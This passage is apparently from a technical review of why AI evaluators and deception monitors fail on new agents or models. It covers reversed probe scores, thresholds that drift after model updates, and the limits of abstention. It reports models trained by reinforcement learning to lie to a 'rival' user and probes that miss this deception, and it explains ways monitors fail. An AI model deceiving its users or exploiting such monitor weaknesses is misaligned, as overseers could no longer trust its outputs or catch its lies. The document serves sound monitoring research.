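The main limitation is that calculating the cosine requires the best target direction, and finding that direction takes labelled target data. A developer who has those labels can use them to measure the source probe's AUROC directly. The geometry is therefore a good explanation of why a probe failed, but it can't be used to predict failure in a domain without labels. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest finding the target direction with an unsupervised method, but leave this for future work.

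### Do more varied training data and target labels help?

Training on more agents seems to help with new agents. The gain in Gill and colleagues' tests, from 0.795 with one training model to 0.835 with two, compares the two-model versions with the average single model. Compared with the better of the two single models, the gain is smaller:

| Unseen model | Better single training model | Both training models | Gain |
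|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.776 | 0.801 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 0.820 | 0.868 | 0.048 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.826 | 0.837 | 0.011 |

The choice of which model's runs to train an evaluator on can matter more than adding runs from another model. On GPT-5-mini's runs, an evaluator trained on Qwen3's runs scored 0.826, while one trained on DeepSeek's scored 0.763. A team that can't easily predict which old agent most resembles the new one still has a good reason to train on several.

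The case for training on more domains is weaker. Doing so helped Precog-RM little on unseen benchmarks, although it has worked for some truth probes. In principle, varied domains should make a probe less likely to rely on a direction that works in only one of them, but they can't rule out a shortcut that works in every training domain and fails in the next. Ying and colleagues recommend the most diverse training data possible, but warn that a broadly trained detector may still miss new types of deception.

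A few target labels are more dependable. On new tasks from benchmarks in its training data, Precog-RM with two labelled runs of each outcome did about as well as, or better than, the best simple classifier with eight of each. Each doubling of the labels after that added only about 0.02 or less:

| Labelled runs of each outcome | Customer service | Function calling | Clinical diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
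| 1 | 0.871 | 0.840 | 0.713 |
| 2 | 0.903 | 0.856 | 0.763 |
| 4 | 0.918 | 0.876 | 0.784 |
| 8 | 0.926 | 0.885 | 0.805 |

The number of labels a team needs depends on the problem. Correcting a base rate means estimating one number. Learning a new direction in a space with thousands of coordinates takes far more data, unless the source data can narrow the choice, as it did for Yoo and Skapars. A team that doesn't know which problem it has should start by labelling a random sample of target runs, because it can use those labels both to estimate the base rate and to check whether the scores still separate successes from failures.

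### Can accuracy be estimated without labels?

Labels are expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate an evaluator's accuracy on the target from unlabelled cases. The simplest method averages the evaluator's confidence. If its average confidence is 90% and its confidence is calibrated, about 90% of its verdicts should be right.

Estimating an evaluator's accuracy from its confidence can fail on agents. In Shi and colleagues' results on TerminalBench with an unseen scaffold and a threshold of 0.85, every success verdict had a calibrated probability of at least 85%, but only 69% of those verdicts were right. A confidence-based estimate would have missed this gap because the calibration labels came from other scaffolds.

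Better methods exist, but each relies on something staying the same. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares two estimates of a radar detector's error rate, AC and POT. As the distribution of the detector's verdicts shifted, POT remained more stable than AC, and most of its errors stayed below 0.1. POT uses the class shares in the training data as its reference, instead of the shares among the detector's verdicts. That should work well if the true shares stay roughly constant, but it would be a poor reference for agents whose success rates range from 25% to 79%.

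*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) studies classifiers for data arranged in networks. In a synthetic test, true accuracy fell as the shift grew, while the accuracy assumed from source data stayed fixed. A label-free estimate followed the decline much more closely, but it overshot on two real datasets. None of these tests involves agents, so the errors may differ in size for agent evaluators, but the results show that an estimate can work under one kind of shift and fail under another.

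Another approach is to train several evaluators and treat disagreement between them as a sign of error. This fails when they all make the same mistake. Choudhury's reward models, for example, all gave rising scores to an agent whose success rate was falling.

No amount of unlabelled data can remove the problem entirely. Suppose two agents produce the same distribution of trajectories, as far as the evaluator can read them, but every outcome is reversed for the second agent. If the evaluator judges 90% of the first agent's runs correctly, it judges only 10% of the second agent's correctly. Any method that uses only the trajectories must give the same estimate of the evaluator's accuracy for both agents, so the estimate must be wrong by at least 40 percentage points for one of them. Reversing every outcome is extreme, but smaller changes in how trajectories relate to outcomes cause smaller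 errors of the same kind.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related result for classifiers that output a set of possible labels and must include the true one at a chosen rate for every class. Without some assumption that links the source to the target, we can use more unlabelled data to learn about the inputs, but not about how they relate to the labels. Guarantees are still possible if we assume, for example, that only the inputs or only the base rate has changed, but we can't confirm that assumption from unlabelled data alone.

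Unlabelled runs are still useful as a warning. If a new agent makes its first edit much later than any agent in the training data, a developer has good reason to collect labels before trusting the evaluator. Runs that resemble the training data are weaker evidence that the evaluator still works, because the same behaviour may now lead to a different outcome.

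## What does it mean when an evaluator scores below chance?

An evaluator with an AUROC far below 0.5 still separates positive from negative cases, but ranks them in the wrong order. A score's polarity (whether higher values mean more or less of the property) often seems to change in new domains. In Kumar's tests of deception probes, for example, 11 of 24 cross-domain AUROCs were below 0.5.

If a truth probe scores below chance on a model that deceives, it's tempting to conclude that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. There are several simpler explanations to check first:

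| Explanation | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Coding or labelling error | One dataset uses 1 for honest answers and another uses 1 for deceptive ones | Read some high- and low-scoring cases, and run the same code on cases with a known result |
| Sampling noise | A useless score happens to get 0.35 on a small test | Compare the result with AUROCs from shuffled labels |
| A method that never fixed the sign | A probe trained without labels | Check whether reversing the score changes the training loss |
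| A real reversal between domains | Attacks score higher than harmless cases in one domain and lower in another | Fix the sign, then test it on fresh labelled cases from the new domain |

### Errors and noise

Label-coding errors are easy to make when benchmarks come from different sources, because someone has to convert their labels to the same convention. One missed conversion turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1. A difference in definitions can also push a score below chance. Ying and colleagues' expectation-inverted probe scored near 0.28 on ordinary truth datasets after training on labels that counted true statements as lies.

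A common check on probes is to shuffle the training labels and confirm that AUROC falls to about 0.5. This can reveal a leak between training and test data but not a reversed label, because shuffled labels give about 0.5 whichever class is coded as positive. *Intention Collapse* (2026) includes this check. One of its probes had a perfect AUROC on its training data and 0.57 on a small test set, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.79. With that much noise, a repeat of the test could easily come out below 0.5.

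For a useless score with m positives, n negatives and no ties, the standard deviation of AUROC is

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)).

With 20 of each, this is 0.092, so about one useless score in 20 falls below 0.35.

The same formula applies to the AUROC of 0.374 that Natarajan and colleagues found when the model was under pressure to deny facts it knows. They list 84 honest and 125 deceptive responses, which gives a standard deviation of 0.041, so the result is about three standard deviations below 0.5. If the responses are independent, a useless score would fall that far from 0.5 about once in 500 tests. Even allowing for the ten datasets in the study, noise is an unlikely explanation.

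### Methods that never fix the sign

An evaluator trained without labels may separate two groups without identifying which is which. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced the best-known method of this kind, contrast-consistent search, which was intended to find out what a language model knows without using labels or relying on the model's answers.

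The method starts with a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes it out once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). It records the model's hidden state for each version. It then subtracts the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word is present. A linear probe converts each hidden state into a probability p that the statement is true. Training minimises

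[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²,

averaged over all the questions. The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, since exactly one of the answers is true. The second pushes one of them towards 0, because otherwise a probe could satisfy the first term by answering 0.5 to everything.

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No". Its loss is 0 + 0.1² = 0.01. A probe that reverses these scores has the same loss, so training can't determine which end of the score means "true".

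Burns and colleagues tried both signs on each test set and reported the higher accuracy. Their method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the model's own calibrated answers. Most of their test sets had about 400 questions, and at that size a useless probe would average about 52% under this rule instead of 50%. The choice of sign therefore can't explain the main result, though it may inflate the weakest individual results.

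This rule causes a bigger problem for transfer, because a probe that ranked true statements higher on one dataset and lower on another would get full credit on both. If their tests on unrelated tasks use the same rule, as their description suggests, those tests can't reveal a reversal.

Labels from the source data can determine the probe's sign. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reverses an unsupervised probe if its AUROC on the source data is below 0.5, then applies it to the target data. Burns and colleagues describe how to use conjunctions to determine the sign without labels. Joining a true statement to a false one with "and" gives a false statement, so the group that contains the conjunctions should be the false one. Neither approach helps if the probe tracks the wrong property. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that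 contrast-consistent search may pick up another prominent difference between the statements instead of the model's knowledge.

### How a truth probe can reverse

A probe trained with correct labels can also reverse. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1." The user claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with a letter, using a code that changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by learning which letter means 1.

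If the code is K for 1 and L for 0, the four possible trials are:

| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | K |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | L |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | L |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | K |

The probe reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, and predicts the secret bit. Suppose we train it only on ally trials, where we expect the model to be honest. The secret bit and the prescribed answer are the same on all of these trials, so training a probe to predict the prescribed answer would use the same hidden states and labels and produce the same weights. We therefore can't tell from the training data whether we have a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

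The two interpretations make opposite predictions about rivals. A truth probe should score rival trials with bit 1 above those with bit 0. But when the bit is 1, the prescribed answer is 0, and vice versa. Every pair that is in the right order for truth is therefore in the wrong order for the prescribed answer, and ties count half in both cases. This means that

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth.

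This equation follows from the labels alone, so an AUROC of 0.1 for truth is the same finding as an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B to play the game, and the trained model lied to the rival on every trial in the evaluation. A probe trained on the model's final layer using ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on held-out rival trials across three training runs. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials, with the secret bit as the label for both, scored 1.000 on the same hidden states in all three runs. The final layer therefore still contained the secret bit in a form a linear probe could read.

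The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the mixed probe had 700 training examples, including labelled rival trials, and the ally probe had about 350. Jayabahu didn't run a version with equal numbers, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels and how much from the larger training set. The larger set is probably not the main cause, because more ally trials would have the same ambiguity, and ally probes with about 350 examples scored 1.000 on rival trials at earlier layers.

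Perfect aliasing allows a reversal but doesn't guarantee one. Jayabahu trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same game with two combinations of step size and batch size. One version lied to the rival every time, and the ally probe scored 0.056. The other gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was, and the ally probe scored 0.815. That constant answer was false on 46.5% of rival trials, so the model could appear to deceive about half the time. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting how often a model lies separately for each true value.

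The prompt states the secret bit, so the mixed probe may simply read a copy of it. In a harder version, the model has to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. Gemma 2 9B played this version under instructions, without reinforcement learning. The mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe reads something the model has computed. Jayabahu tried three times to train a model to lie only to rivals in this version, but every attempt failed, so the main result applies only to a stated bit.

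A probe may also read a bit that has no effect on the model's answer. When Jayabahu pushed the fully deceptive Gemma model's hidden states along the mixed probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

### Refitted and frozen probes

A developer who compares several prompts or versions of a model faces a related problem. They can train a new probe for each condition (refitting) or train one probe and apply it unchanged to all of them (freezing). With refitting, a difference in AUROC could come from the model's hidden states or from the probe's weights.

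Jayabahu tested a frozen probe and refitted probes on 15 versions of the instruction to lie to rivals, all given to the same Llama-3.1-8B model. The frozen probe was trained on ally trials from one version and tested on the other 14. Its AUROCs for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. The refitted probes were each trained on ally trials from the version under test, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000.

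The refitted and frozen probes differed most on one version of the prompt, where they scored 0.080 and 0.986 respectively on the same rival trials. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, so ordinary validation gave no reason to prefer either. A developer who saw only the 0.080 might conclude that this prompt had made the model hide the truth, although the frozen probe still detected it almost perfectly.

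The model's behaviour doesn't explain the difference either. With two of the prompts, the model lied to rivals on about 80% of trials, yet the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Across 12 pairs of prompts with similar rates of lying, the median difference between the refitted probes' scores was 0.335. For the frozen probe, the median difference was 0.025 across the 10 pairs with scores for both prompts.

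Jayabahu applied a frozen mixed probe, trained on the version of the game that states a bit, to the version where the model has to infer the bit. Its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both scores before attributing a difference to the model. The frozen score shows whether the old probe still works, and the refitted score shows whether a new probe could learn the property from the new data.

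Jayabahu's other main recommendation is to train truth probes on both honest and deceptive cases when labelled deceptive cases exist. People building a monitor often can't do this, because nobody may have caught the model deceiving yet. In that situation, a low AUROC isn't enough to show that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

### Does aliasing explain earlier results?

Jayabahu mentions two published results below chance but doesn't claim that perfect aliasing caused them. One is the score of 0.374 that Natarajan and colleagues got with the default pair of training prompts. They treat it as a sign that the probe needs improvement, and don't claim that the model has stopped representing the truth.

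Their examples suggest a cause similar to Jayabahu's. In one, the prompt makes the model a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether the company knew about software problems before two crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the default probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to whether an answer suits the role, and so flag a truthful answer when the role calls for a lie. This is only a hypothesis, based on individual cases.

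A probe trained with a prompt about dishonesty under pressure raised AUROC on this dataset from 0.374 to 0.697. But reversing the default probe's scores would have given 0.626, so most of the 0.323 improvement could come from correcting the direction rather than from separating the two classes better.

The other result is from *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026). According to Jayabahu, probes tested outside their training domain had a mean AUROC of 0.376 across four models after reinforcement learning, with a standard deviation of 0.261. If that is the spread of the individual results, at least one must be above chance (0.5), because values between 0 and 0.5 with that mean can't vary so much. The average therefore doesn't show that the probes' rankings were reversed in every case.

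### Reversals in two other detectors

A detector of AI-generated images can have its score reversed, depending on both the source of the images and a setting of the detector. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested a score that needs no training, so it isn't a learned evaluator, but its direction can reverse in the same way. The score measures how much an image model's representation of an image changes when random noise is added. It is based on the assumption that this change is smaller for real photographs than for generated images.

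They tested 800 real images and 100 from each of seven generators. These are the AUROCs for three of the generators at three noise levels:

| Generator | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 0.967 | 0.933 | 0.446 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.534 | 0.405 | 0.149 |
| Wukong | 0.598 | 0.444 | 0.169 |

At the lowest noise level, all seven generators were above 0.5. At the highest, six of the seven were below it.

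Zhou and Wang checked whether an error in their code had caused this. They used one formula for every image, so a simple sign error would have reversed the results for every generator. The raw scores were also consistent with the AUROCs. At a noise level of 0.05, images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 changed less than real images, with an average similarity between the original and noised versions of 0.9568, compared with 0.9465 for real images. A second scoring run and a separate implementation of AUROC gave consistent results.

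Sampling error is also an unlikely explanation. With 100 generated and 800 real images, the result for an uninformative score would vary around chance with a standard deviation of 0.031. Wukong's 0.444 is only 1.8 standard deviations below chance, but its fall to 0.169 at the highest noise level makes a real reversal much more convincing.

In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found that a monitor for language model agents scored attacks lower than harmless cases, the reverse of what they expected. They applied an existing probe to the end of the prompt in 81 attack scenarios and 45 harmless ones. The average score was 0.11 for attacks and 0.62 for harmless cases. Inverting the score gave an AUROC of 0.913 (95% interval 0.841 to 0.970), so the AUROC in the original direction was 0.087.

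Revankar and colleagues acknowledge that they "observed empirically rather than predicted a priori" that the direction was reversed. The result is more than seven standard deviations from 0.5, so noise can't explain it. The direction was also reversed in an experiment with 40 scenarios on the same language model, where the separation was perfect. Revankar and colleagues tested the inverted score on 50 random halves of the 126 scenarios, and it averaged 0.911. Every half comes from the same collection, so this only shows that the direction is stable within that collection. None of these results establish that the inverted direction will work on another model or a different collection of attacks. Revankar and colleagues suggest a prospective test on a new model family, which would provide much better evidence.

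### Why the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC misleads

Some researchers avoid the question of direction by reporting whichever is larger, AUROC or 1 − AUROC. This makes a useless score look slightly useful. If A is the AUROC, the reported number is

max(A, 1 − A) = 0.5 + |A − 0.5|.

Chance differences in either direction therefore raise the result. For a useless score, A is approximately normal around 0.5, and its average distance from 0.5 is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. With 20 positives and 20 negatives, the expected result is 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.092, or about 0.57. The bias shrinks with larger samples:

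| Cases in each class | Expected result for a useless score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 0.51 |

Averaging over more domains doesn't remove the bias from reporting the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. Suppose a researcher tests a useless score on ten domains, with 20 cases of each class in every domain. The average signed AUROC will be close to 0.5. The average of the larger values will be about 0.57, with a standard error of about 0.02, so it will look like a small but consistent effect.

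Choosing the layer after seeing the results makes the bias worse. In one comparison in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a probe's mean AUROC ranged from 0.19 to 0.96 depending on the layer. The paper accounts for this choice with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels many times, finds the best AUROC across all layers for each shuffle, and checks whether the real best AUROC exceeds those values. A researcher who also chose the sign after seeing the results should repeat that selection for each shuffle.

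Reporting the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC also hides real reversals. An AUROC of 0.9 in one domain and 0.1 in another would both be reported as 0.9, although no single threshold would work in both domains.

### Why pooling hides a reversal

Pooling cases from several domains can also hide a reversal. Zhou and Wang report a pooled AUROC of 0.692 at a noise level of 0.05, while the results for individual generators range from 0.408 to 0.931 (their two sets of results at this noise level differ slightly). Each generator contributed 100 images, and all seven were compared with the same real images, so the pooled AUROC is exactly the average of the seven individual AUROCs. The detector is excellent on BigGAN and worse than guessing on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but a developer who saw only the pooled figure would expect it to be mediocre on every generator.

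Above-chance results in one domain and below-chance results in another can cancel completely when pooled. Suppose an evaluator gives 0.9 to every positive and 0.1 to every negative in domain A, but does the opposite in domain B, and both domains have the same number of positives and the same number of negatives. A quarter of all positive-negative pairs are within A, and the evaluator ranks them all correctly. Another quarter are within B, and it ranks them all incorrectly. The remaining half combine cases from different domains and are all ties. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is chance level, even though the evaluator's scores separate the classes perfectly within each domain.

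A detector whose scores are reversed on some data can also weaken a combination of detectors. Zhou and Wang averaged their noise score with the better of their two image-reconstruction scores, which often succeeded where the noise score failed. The combination scored 0.829, slightly below the 0.835 of the reconstruction score alone. They attribute this to the noise score's reversed direction on some generators.

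### How to check polarity

A developer can avoid most of these problems by settling the direction before looking at the target results:

1. Fix the direction on labelled source data. Write down what a high score means, and confirm it on source cases that played no part in training.
2. Apply the score to each target without changing its sign, and report the signed AUROC for every target separately.
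3. If a result is below 0.5, check the labels and a few raw scores, then test whether the difference from 0.5 is larger than chance would produce. The test should allow for the number of targets, since one of 20 useless results will often look significant.
4. Reverse the score only if labelled cases from that target support it, and measure the final AUROC on different cases.

The last step needs fewer labels when the reversal is stronger. If the true AUROC is 0.374, a sample of 10 positives and 10 negatives will give an AUROC below 0.5 about 84% of the time, and a sample of 25 of each will do so about 94% of the time. If the true AUROC is 0.087, even 10 of each will almost always be enough.

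### Should a developer flip a reversed score?

The argument for flipping is that a score with an AUROC of 0.087 contains a lot of information about the label, which would be wasted if we discarded the score. Choosing between two signs also takes far fewer labels than learning the thousands of weights in a new probe. In the Gaussian model of transfer described earlier, reversing the probe's direction turns a negative cosine into a positive one of the same size.

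However, reversing an evaluator's scores works only if the developer knows which cases need it. Reversing the noise detector would raise its AUROC on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.408 to 0.592, but lower it on BigGAN from 0.931 to 0.069. A service that receives images from unknown generators can't tell which scores to reverse. Similarly, in Jayabahu's game, reversing the ally probe would give almost perfect results on rivals, but would probably rank ally trials backwards, since the probe was trained on those. Anyone monitoring the model would need to know whether the model represents the user as an ally before they could interpret the score.

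A reversal may also mean that the evaluator measures something other than the intended property. If a truth probe tracks the prescribed answer instead, flipping it works only as long as the model gives rivals the opposite of the truth. The ally probe scored 0.056 on one of Jayabahu's two Llama models and 0.815 on the other, although the models differ only in their training settings. Flipping the probe after testing the first model would raise its score there to 0.944 but lower its score on the second to 0.185.

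Flipping is therefore reasonable when the developer can identify the target domain, has labelled cases from it, and expects its conditions to stay the same. The result is few-shot transfer, because the developer used target labels to choose the direction of the scores. Retraining the evaluator on those labels is also worth trying, since flipping only reverses the order of the scores and doesn't separate the classes any further. An AUROC of 0.374 becomes only 0.626, which is still too weak for most monitoring.

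## How many cases does the evaluator decide, and do its thresholds still hold?

An evaluator can raise its accuracy by abstaining, or giving no verdict, when its score is too close to call. Its accuracy therefore means little without its coverage, the share of eligible cases on which it gives a verdict. Coverage depends on a threshold, and a threshold chosen on old agents may give very different results on new ones.

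### The curve of error against coverage

Suppose an evaluator judges ten runs, and we sort its verdicts from most to least confident. The first six are right, the seventh is wrong, the eighth is right, and the last two are wrong. If it decides only the top six, its coverage is 60% and its error rate is 0. If it decides the top eight, one verdict is wrong (12.5%), and if it decides all ten, three are wrong (30%). Plotting error rate against coverage gives the error–coverage curve, which should rise as coverage grows. A flat curve means that confidence is unrelated to correctness, so abstaining on the least confident verdicts doesn't lower the error rate.

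Shi and colleagues raised the early-stopping threshold from 0.75 to 0.97 on SWE-bench Verified. As expected, the share of runs decided fell, from about 79% to 20%, and so did the error rate among those runs, from 12% to 4%.

On TerminalBench with an unseen scaffold, the curve breaks down at the strict end:

| Threshold | Precision of failure verdicts | Runs called failures | Precision of success verdicts | Runs called successes |
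|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 87.0% | 23.4% | 61.4% | 14.6% |
| 0.80 | 88.8% | 17.5% | 65.5% | 10.3% |
| 0.85 | 91.8% | 11.2% | 69.0% | 6.2% |
| 0.90 | 93.3% | 5.1% | 77.0% | 2.8% |
| 0.95 | 92.7% | 0.8% | 65.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.97 | 100.0% | 0.2% | 36.8% | 0.1% |

The failure predictor in the last row has the highest precision, but it decides only 0.2% of the 6,757 runs. That is between 10 and 17 runs, which is too few to establish a precision near 100%, and the predictor would save almost no computation.

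The success predictor gets worse at the strictest thresholds. The 36.8% in its last row is probably an average over held-out agents, because the row covers only 4 to 10 runs and no whole number of correct verdicts out of so few gives that percentage. The drop between 0.90 and 0.95 is based on slightly more data. The table implies that runs whose highest success score fell between those thresholds succeeded about 80% of the time, while runs that scored above 0.95 succeeded only 66% of the time. Only about 40 runs scored above 0.95, so this difference could be due to chance. Still, a developer who raises the threshold for a new scaffold can't assume that the remaining verdicts will be more reliable.

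### Bounds for the undecided cases

If an evaluator decides a share c of cases and gets a share a of those right, its correct verdicts make up ca of all cases. Forced to decide the remaining 1 − c as well, it might get all of them wrong or all of them right. Its accuracy over all cases therefore lies between

ca and ca + 1 − c.

Shi and colleagues report a coverage of about 35% and an accuracy of 95% at their recommended setting on SWE-bench Verified, so accuracy over all runs lies between 33% and 98%. The gap between these bounds is always 1 − c, the share of undecided runs, however accurate the evaluator is on the runs it decides. Guessing at random on the undecided runs would give an overall accuracy of about 66%. We can't assume the evaluator would be 95% accurate on those runs too, because its confidence was low on them.

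A threshold sweep can narrow the bounds. At a threshold of 0.75, the same evaluator decided 79% of runs and got 88% of them right. Its accuracy over all runs must then be between 69% and 91%. This range is much more informative, although accuracy on the decided runs is lower.

### When abstention costs accuracy

Abstention lowers accuracy only if there is no more reliable way to score the undecided cases. Shi and colleagues let undecided runs finish and score them with the benchmark, so the recorded outcomes are correct for about 98% of runs, the upper bound given above. This takes more computation, because 65% of the runs go to full length. Without this fallback, an agent's true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 85%, and the evaluator would be useless for comparing agents. Even with the fallback, Shi and colleagues recommend full runs for official leaderboard scores.

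A deception monitor on a deployed agent has no test suite to settle the cases it leaves undecided. Human reviewers can take these cases, but at 35% coverage a monitor that checks 1,000 transcripts a day would send them 650. If the developer lets undecided transcripts through instead, abstaining has the same effect as a verdict of "honest", and the developer should count it that way when calculating accuracy.

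Gill and colleagues tested abstention with the version of Precog-RM that stops a run once its confidence in either outcome passes a threshold θ. On held-out tasks from benchmarks in its training data, the results were:

| Benchmark | Runs stopped at θ = 0.9 | Accuracy | Runs stopped at θ = 0.8 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 45% | 84% | 69% | 74% |
| Function calling | 37% | 90% | 56% | 77% |

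Three of the four accuracies are below the confidence the predictor needed to stop a run. On clinical diagnosis, accuracy was near chance at every threshold, yet the predictor stopped 25% of runs at θ = 0.8, and about half of those verdicts were wrong. Gill and colleagues call this correct abstention because the predictor stopped far fewer runs than on the other benchmarks, but a predictor with no useful signal should stop none.

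Fallbacks also affect which labels a team collects. If only undecided runs finish, the team gets no labels for checking the evaluator's verdicts. In some reinforcement learning experiments, Gill and colleagues let the first four runs in every group of 16 finish regardless of the predictor's score, which would supply such labels.

### Cases that never enter the test

Researchers often remove cases before the evaluator sees them. The inclusion rate is the share of all cases that remain. It differs from coverage because the researcher chooses which cases to remove, often using information that a deployed evaluator would not have.

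Gill and colleagues held out 54 tasks from Tau2-Bench (customer service), 60 from BFCLv3 (function calling) and 64 from AgentClinic (clinical diagnosis). These are the numbers that remained in their main test:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Bench (54) | 28 (52%) | 38 (70%) | 41 (76%) |
| BFCLv3 (60) | 50 (83%) | 40 (67%) | 20 (33%) |
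| AgentClinic (64) | 14 (22%) | 13 (20%) | 13 (20%) |

They applied three filters, each for a sensible reason:

| Filter | Reason | What the result doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| On Tau2-Bench and BFCLv3, drop tasks that Qwen3 always solved or always failed in ten trial runs | AUROC within a task needs both outcomes | Tasks that are very easy or very hard for Qwen3, even if other models' results vary |
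| Require at least five successes and five failures in the judged model's 50 runs | Four of each serve as labelled examples, and at least one of each must remain for the test | Tasks that the judged model solves less than 10% or more than 90% of the time |
| On AgentClinic, keep only cases where the success rate clearly drops by more than ten points when the agent can't order tests | The agent can often reach a diagnosis from its own medical knowledge | Cases where the tests make no confirmed difference |

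The trial runs removed many tasks before the held-out split. Of Tau2-Bench's 278 official tasks in the three areas the paper used, 200 passed. On BFCLv3, the paper tried 400 of the 800 tasks, and 200 passed. It describes the held-out tasks as a third of each benchmark, but a third of 200 is about 67, and the held-out sets have 54 and 60 tasks. Some tasks may have dropped out at a stage the paper doesn't describe.

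The AgentClinic filter removed 62% to 83% of the cases with mixed outcomes, depending on the model. It's unclear whether this made Precog-RM look better or worse. In the main text, Gill and colleagues argue that without the filter, a classifier could separate successes from failures even if it didn't read the trajectory, which suggests the removed cases are easy. In an appendix, they argue that no classifier should be expected to do well on those cases, because the outcome depends little on the trajectory. Publishing the AUROC on the removed cases would resolve whether the filter helped or hurt Precog-RM's results.

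The filters also make models harder to compare, since each model has its own set of tasks. Gill and colleagues repeated the test on tasks that passed the filters for all three models, but only 12, 12 and 4 tasks remained on the three benchmarks. The broad pattern was the same, but they warn against interpreting differences below about 0.05.

A team can't apply these filters to a new agent until it has run each task many times and checked the outcomes. The shares of runs left after filtering and after abstention also multiply. On Tau2-Bench, about 66% of model and held-out task combinations stayed in the test after filtering, and the mid-run predictor decided 45% of runs at θ = 0.9. If the mid-run test used the same filters, the predictor decided only about 30% of all held-out runs.

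A dataset can include nearly every run. Sixteen agents attempting 500 issues would produce 8,000 runs, and Shi and colleagues have 7,805 (98%). They discard runs of fewer than ten steps when preparing training data, which may explain some of the missing 195. Very short runs probably include crashes and attempts the agent gave up on early, so even a small exclusion like this is worth reporting.

### Why a threshold can fail when AUROC holds

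AUROC compares cases from the target only with each other, while a threshold compares them with a fixed number from the source. Suppose a deception probe's scores for honest responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for deceptive responses have mean 3 and the same spread. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of honest responses. Now suppose that a new agent's responses all score higher or lower by the same amount:

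| Change in every score | Honest responses flagged | Deceptive responses flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| +1 | 9% | 95% | 0.98 |

The monitor ranks cases equally well in every row, but it either misses most of the deception or raises nine times as many false alarms as planned. When an evaluator can abstain, the share of cases it decides drifts in the same way. This is why the failure predictor built by Shi and colleagues could decide far fewer runs with an unseen scaffold than with an unseen model at the same threshold.

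The same thing happens when a developer updates a real language model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied linear probes that flag harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold.

In the first phase of the study, the false positive rate at least doubled in 8 of 9 comparisons. In the second, it at least doubled in 2 of 9 and fell by at least half in another. The phases used different kinds of update and different input formats, so it isn't clear why the first was so much worse. In the most extreme case, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across all 18 comparisons, so a developer who monitored only AUROC would have missed these changes in the false positive rate.

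Shire and Kim could usually explain the drift from two numbers, the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores after the update. In 63 comparisons with preregistered predictions, these two numbers gave the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 about 90% of the time. The figure was 77% for the 22 comparisons where the rate had actually changed.

They also turned this into a warning that needs no new labels. A developer stores some harmless prompts, scores them again after each update, and estimates the new false positive rate from the mean and spread of the scores. Across many layers and updates, this check flagged 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, and correctly passed 90% of the others. A check based on AUROC flagged 2% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved. A general statistical test for any change in the scores flagged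 most of them, but correctly passed only 54% of the others.

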